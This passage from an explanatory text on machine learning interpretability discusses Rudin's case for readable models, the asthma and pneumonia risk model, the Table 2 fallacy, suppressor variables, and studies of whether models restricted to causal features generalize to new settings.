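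Users of the graph-based methods can at least see the assumed arrows and object to any they think are wrong. FADO's causal assumptions are in its training simulations, and it has no input for background knowledge about the data. A hospital may know that kidney disease cannot affect a patient's age, but FADO can only take this into account if the simulations are changed and the network is retrained.

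## Interpretable models and models restricted to causal features

The methods so far explain a model that is already trained. Developers can also train a different model, either one simple enough for people to read directly or one that uses only causes of the outcome as inputs.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should stop using such models for decisions like bail and medical treatment. The usual way to explain a black box is to build a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin points out that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box in every case, nobody would need the black box. If the imitation matches in 90 percent of cases,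 users do not know which 10 percent it gets wrong.

A model that accurately imitates another model's predictions may still use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered even after they allowed for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But Rudin argues that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Because age and criminal history correlate with race, a linear imitation could attribute some of their effect to race.

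This objection applies less to SHAP than to an imitation, because SHAP's scores come from running the model itself. But the two lenders' models had identical scores even though one predicted refusal when either sign was present and the other only when both were, so accurate scores can leave a reader unsure how the model works. A readable model removes that doubt. If a model only adds up one term for each feature, a feature's interventional Shapley value is its term minus the average of that term. The terms therefore contain everything in the scores, and they also show how the prediction would change if the features had other values.

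Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of three if-then rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes. It predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Using fewer inputs also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain an error. A judge can also read the rules, see that they ignore how serious the current charge is, and consider the charge's seriousness separately.

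Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not how the world works. The case for readable models does not depend on the models being causal.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another model produced rules that people could read. According to one of them, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe what followed in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

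*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that when the researchers asked doctors about the rule, the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. They considered asthma so dangerous for pneumonia patients that hospitals admitted these patients immediately, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

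Some invented figures show why the rule was dangerous. Suppose that 25 percent of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if they stayed at home, that 5 percent die in intensive care, and that nearly all of them go to intensive care. The records then give

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma})\approx 5\%,$$

which is well below the 11 percent of all patients who died in the data that Caruana and colleagues used. But a hospital that is deciding whom to send home needs to know

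$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma},\,do(\text{stay at home}))=25\%.$$

The project used logistic regression, a simpler and less accurate model, instead of the neural networks. The regression model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but its developers could see the weight and change it. They could also have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody would notice, such as a lower risk for pregnant women who had received especially aggressive treatment.

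Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a more flexible kind of readable model:

$$\text{log-odds of death}=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

Each $f_i$ is a curve that the developers can plot, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of features. Their model had 46 features and kept only ten of the possible pairs, which gave 56 plots. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which no one on the original project had noticed. The plot for heart rate had an odd shape because the dataset contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently considered all of these normal and entered them as zero.

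The plots showed how the model used asthma, but not why asthma was associated with fewer deaths. None of the 46 features recorded whether a patient went to intensive care, so the explanation had to come from doctors who knew how hospitals treated such patients. Judging the model also required knowing its purpose. Caruana (2022) notes that the original model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under the usual care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

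Caruana and colleagues suggest repairing the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the term would still be wrong, because the model would then treat asthma as harmless. Redrawing it requires an estimate that is hard to get from the records, because so few patients with asthma stayed at home, and Caruana points out that it would be unethical to collect the missing data. The developers also can't check the repair against the old records, because a model that correctly predicts what would happen at home will do worse on patients who went to intensive care.

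### What readability costs in accuracy

Caruana and colleagues compared the AUROCs of their models with those of two black-box methods on the pneumonia data and on a much larger dataset on 30-day hospital readmission.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
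| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable models were almost as accurate as the others. This is consistent with Rudin's view that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth for tables of meaningful features. In Rudin's work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed mistakes in the data that the researchers could then correct.

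These comparisons are fairly old and do not settle how readable models compare with newer methods for tabular data. Simple models also fail completely in some easily constructed cases. The earlier fraud check flags applications with exactly one of two boxes ticked. If half of applicants tick each box, independently of the other, the best model with one term for each box predicts 0.5 for everyone, but adding a term for the pair makes it perfect. Whether a readable model is good enough depends on how many such combinations matter.

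A model can also be too long to read, even if its form is readable. The model for hospital returns had more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues picked three patients and showed the six terms that added most to each one's risk. This is again a feature attribution, though it is exact for the terms it shows.

### The Table 2 fallacy

People who can see a model's weights may be even more tempted to treat them as causal effects. Epidemiologists call a common version of this mistake the Table 2 fallacy, a name Westreich and Greenland gave it in 2013. *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes* (2016) explains that the first table in a medical paper often describes the patients, and the second lists all the coefficients from a regression. Listing the coefficients together suggests that they all mean the same kind of thing.

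Suppose researchers want to know how blood pressure affects a score for kidney damage. They also record smoking and insulin prescriptions. In this population, everyone with diabetes takes insulin and nobody else does, and insulin has no effect on the kidneys. The true equations are:

- blood pressure := 0.5 × smoking + 0.3 × diabetes + noise
- kidney damage := 0.4 × blood pressure + 0.1 × smoking + 0.5 × diabetes + noise

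With enough data, a regression on the three recorded features finds these weights:

| Feature | Weight | Effect on kidney damage of raising the feature by 1 in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Smoking | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Insulin | 0.5 | 0 |

The researchers included smoking and insulin to get the weight for blood pressure right, and they succeeded, but it is the only weight that is a total effect. The weight for smoking leaves out the 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 that acts through blood pressure, and the weight for insulin is really the direct effect of diabetes. *Generalised linear models for prognosis and intervention* (2019) makes the same point about a regression designed to estimate how chemotherapy affects the risk of blood clots. Its coefficient for chemotherapy can have a causal meaning if the assumptions hold, but its other coefficients generally cannot be read as total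 effects.

Regression output doesn't show what each coefficient means. *Epidemiology of exposure to mixtures* (2020) shows that two different causal graphs can produce exactly the same coefficients. Suppose that two pollutants each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and that a regression of some health outcome on both gives weights of 0.25 and −0.15. These could be the true effects. The same weights would also result if neither pollutant had any effect, but an unrecorded factor that affects both the first pollutant and the outcome gave them a covariance of 0.16. In that case, adding the second pollutant to the regression raises the false effect of the first from 0.16 to 0.16/(1 − 0.6²) = 0.25 and gives the second a false protective effect of 0.15.

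### Suppressor variables

A feature can have a large weight even though it has no relationship with the outcome at all, causal or otherwise. Suppose a vet weighs a cat by standing on the scales with the cat and then without it. Write $y$ for the cat's weight and $d$ for the vet's:

$$x_1=y+d,\qquad x_2=d,\qquad \hat y=x_1-x_2=y.$$

This model predicts perfectly and is about as readable as a model can be. Its coefficient on the vet's weight is −1, although heavier vets do not have lighter cats. Features like $x_2$ are suppressor variables. They contain no information about the outcome by themselves, but a good model needs them to remove noise from another feature. The combined reading is a collider of the two weights, like the glucose reading in the earlier diabetes example, which was easier to interpret with information about breakfast.

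Attribution scores have the same problem. If a vet weighs 80 kilograms and a cat weighs 5, and the averages are 70 and 4, the interventional Shapley values are +11 for the combined reading and −10 for the vet's weight. They add up to the 1 kilogram by which this cat exceeds the average. If someone types the vet's weight as 81, the prediction falls by 1. But if the vet actually gains a kilogram and the cat's weight doesn't change, both readings rise by 1 and the prediction stays the same.

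*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a more realistic case, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model subtracts the part that age accounts for. Someone who sees the resulting negative weight on age could conclude that getting older protects against the disease. An auditor might reject the model for discriminating by age, even though it uses age only to adjust blood pressure.

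In 2014, Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction for linear models in a paper on brain imaging. In place of the weight, they compute how each feature varies with the prediction, which they call the activation pattern:

$$a_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,\hat y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}.$$

For the vet, this gives 1 for the combined reading and 0 for the vet's own weight. Such examples refute the idea that a visible weight shows that a feature is related to the outcome. According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), they also refute the widespread belief, which it attributes to Rudin among others, that linear models are easy to interpret. That goes too far as a reply to Rudin, because anyone can see how the vet's model computes its answer, and this is the kind of understanding Rudin asks for.

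*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends the correction to models made of curves. A curve that rises or falls does not imply that its feature is associated with the outcome, for the same reason that a nonzero weight does not. The paper's method, PatternGAM, measures how the values of each curve vary with the whole prediction and rescales the curve to match the feature's own relationship with the outcome, which makes a suppressor's curve flat. On test images where the informative regions were known, PatternGAM did significantly better than popular attribution methods and than reading the curves directly.

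In hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database, Clark and colleagues found several ways a curve can mislead readers about mortality. One feature had no association with death, but the model used it anyway. Another was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the opposite direction. A third predicted death by itself, but the model did not use it once the other features were available.

The corrected curves no longer add up to the model's prediction, so a reader who wants to know what the model will predict for a new patient still needs the originals. An activation pattern also shows association, not causation. Yellow fingertips, for example, would keep a nonzero pattern in a model of gum disease because they are correlated with the disease.

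### Equally accurate models with different features

Three rules match the accuracy of COMPAS while using far less information. Correlated features often make this possible.

Suppose two blood tests each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The outcome is half of one plus half of the other, plus noise with variance 1. The best model uses both equally. A developer who wants a shorter model could drop either test and give the other a weight of 0.95.

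| Model | Weight on test A | Weight on test B | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Test A only | 0.95 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Test B only | 0 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

With 100 test cases, the difference between using both tests and using one is about one standard error, so the developer would probably not notice it. The two short models are equally accurate even with unlimited data. All three models are readable, and raising test A's entry by 1 has a different effect in each.

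Changing test A in the patient has the same effect whichever model the developer picks, so at most one of the three weights can equal that effect, and possibly none does. Readable models are particularly prone to this problem because developers often keep them short by dropping overlapping features. This overlap makes it possible to find a simple, accurate model, but it also makes it risky to draw conclusions from the features in that model. Caruana and colleagues similarly warn that some of their curves would change if they added or removed correlated features and retrained the model.

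### The argument for using only causes

Readable models can rely on symptoms, suppressors and stand-ins, so one could try to exclude such features from the start. Supporters mainly claim that a model that uses only causes will keep working when it is used in a new hospital, state or year. They do not usually promise that every weight will be a causal effect.

In a structural causal model, interventions on other variables do not change the equation for the outcome $Y$. The probability of $Y$ given all its direct causes therefore stays the same even when the causes or the symptoms change. But the probability of $Y$ given a symptom can change if a new hospital measures or treats that symptom differently.

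For example, let $X$ be a cause and $S$ a symptom:

$$Y:=X+\text{noise},\qquad S:=Y+\text{separate noise},$$

where both noise terms have variance 1. The best prediction from $X$ alone is $X$, with a mean squared error of 1. The best prediction from both features is halfway between $X$ and $S$, with an error of 0.5. Now the model moves to a hospital whose equipment reads the symptom too high by $c$. The error of the model with both features becomes $0.5+0.25c^2$.

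| Shift in the symptom, $c$ | Error with the cause only | Error with cause and symptom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.75 |

The model that uses only the cause has the lower worst-case error, because its error never changes, while the other model's error has no upper limit. But it is less accurate than the other model until the shift exceeds about 1.4, which is more than the standard deviation of the noise in the symptom. The guarantee also holds only if the data include all the direct causes and the new setting does not change how they produce the outcome.

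### Nastl and Hardt's test

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested whether this works on real data, using 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset had a natural division, so they could train models in some settings and test them in others. In the diabetes task, the settings were racial groups.

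The researchers sorted the features by consulting published research and a doctor. "Causal" features almost certainly affect the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects them. The broader category of "arguably causal" features adds those that plausibly affect the outcome, or that may both affect it and be affected by it. Of the 25 features for diabetes, 4 were causal, among them education and former smoking. Another 13, such as obesity and diet, were only arguably causal. The researchers classed six more, including high blood pressure, as effects of diabetes.

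They then trained about 42,000 models of many kinds and compared the best ones for each set of features. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate in both the original and the new settings, within the margin of error. Models with arguably causal features came next, and models with only causal features came last. In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features also lost significantly more accuracy in the new setting than models with all the features. They lost less only when predicting hospital deaths, because the causal model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

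In all five tasks that included effects of the outcome as features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new settings. Training methods inspired by causal theory did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Causal discovery algorithms rarely found any causes. When the PC algorithm did, it listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

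Sorting features by hand inevitably leads to some mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt also removed or added single features and tried 500 random feature sets for each task. The conclusion held for every task except predicting whether students answer a question correctly. In that task, removing the skill that the question tested improved accuracy in new settings, even though the skill is plainly a cause of answering correctly.

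The strictly causal sets were a weak competitor. For two tasks based on intensive-care records, they had 5 features out of 7,491, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome. The arguably causal sets make for a fairer comparison, and there the difference is small. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, report average accuracies for XGBoost on eight of the datasets, using the same sets of features:

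| Features | Original settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% |

A neural network in the same study scored slightly higher in new settings with only the arguably causal features (73.8 percent) than with all features (73.3 percent), so the results do not show that non-causal features help much. But leaving them out brought no general benefit, and keeping only the surest causes made performance clearly worse.

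### Replies and later work

Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory, but they conclude that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. They note that this would not surprise social scientists. For example, smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but much less in California.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the test did not assess causal features fairly. In three of the datasets, many features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income data, had the least stable relationships with the outcome, while many non-causal features hardly shifted. Machlanski and colleagues infer that the labels were wrong or that unrecorded variables confounded the relationships. Either is possible, but a developer with the same data would face the same difficulty, and one who had to check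 which features were stable before choosing them would be choosing by stability rather than by causal label.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case where the causal model wins. They generated the outcome as

$$y=ax+s\,\mathbf b^{\top}\mathbf r+\text{noise},$$

with $s=1$ in training, and called $x$ the causal feature and $\mathbf r$ the non-causal ones. When $s$ changed to −1, the model that used only $x$ was more accurate. But if this is how the outcome comes about, then $\mathbf r$ affects it too, and what changed was the effect of a cause. The simulation shows the value of avoiding unstable features, which need not be the non-causal ones.

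Reddy and colleagues attribute this to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between settings. On their account, non-causal features help because they carry information about these unrecorded confounders. In the first lender's case, salary affects repayment and the bank balance does not, so a model restricted to causes would forecast 0.25 × salary + 3,000. In a region where people have on average 2,000 dollars more thrift, its forecasts would be on average 1,000 dollars too low. The model that also uses the balance would still be right, because the balance reflects the extra thrift. It would go wrong if applicants started borrowing from relatives to fill their accounts.

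The evidence that this happened in the benchmark data is weaker. Reddy and colleagues found that the features, the outcomes and the relationships between them all differed across settings, and took this as a sign of shifting hidden confounders. But other changes could produce the same differences. For instance, states have different rules for who can get food stamps, which changes how income affects the outcome without any confounder.

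Supporters of restricting models to causal inputs have found the same pattern in their own results. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) proves that its model, which uses only direct causes, has the best worst-case performance. In its experiments, however, a version that used all the variables performed better. This is evidence against restricting the inputs, although the paper presents it as further support for its method.

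It is more promising to use causal knowledge to narrow down the candidate models, then choose among them using a few cases from the new setting. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. The causes of the cancer should still predict it in the same way, one symptom will not, and it is unknown whether a second symptom will. This leaves two candidate models, one that uses only the causes and one that adds the uncertain symptom, both trained on plentiful data from the original population.

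For linear models, Kostin and colleagues proved when a small sample of $n$ labelled cases from the new population is enough to choose. Roughly, the errors of the candidates there must differ by at least

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{n}.$$

With smaller differences, no method can reliably do as well as the better candidate. Picking the candidate with the lowest sample error may require a difference of order $1/\sqrt n$, so with 100 cases their more careful procedure can detect differences about ten times smaller, ignoring constants. They also show that large shifts in linear systems lead to large differences between candidates, so causal knowledge helps most when the new setting differs greatly from the old one.

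Nastl and Hardt name predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a task where causal methods may prove useful, but restricting the inputs to causes would not be enough. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so a causes-only model would keep it as an input. The model would still learn that asthma lowers the risk, because the records do not include who went to intensive care.
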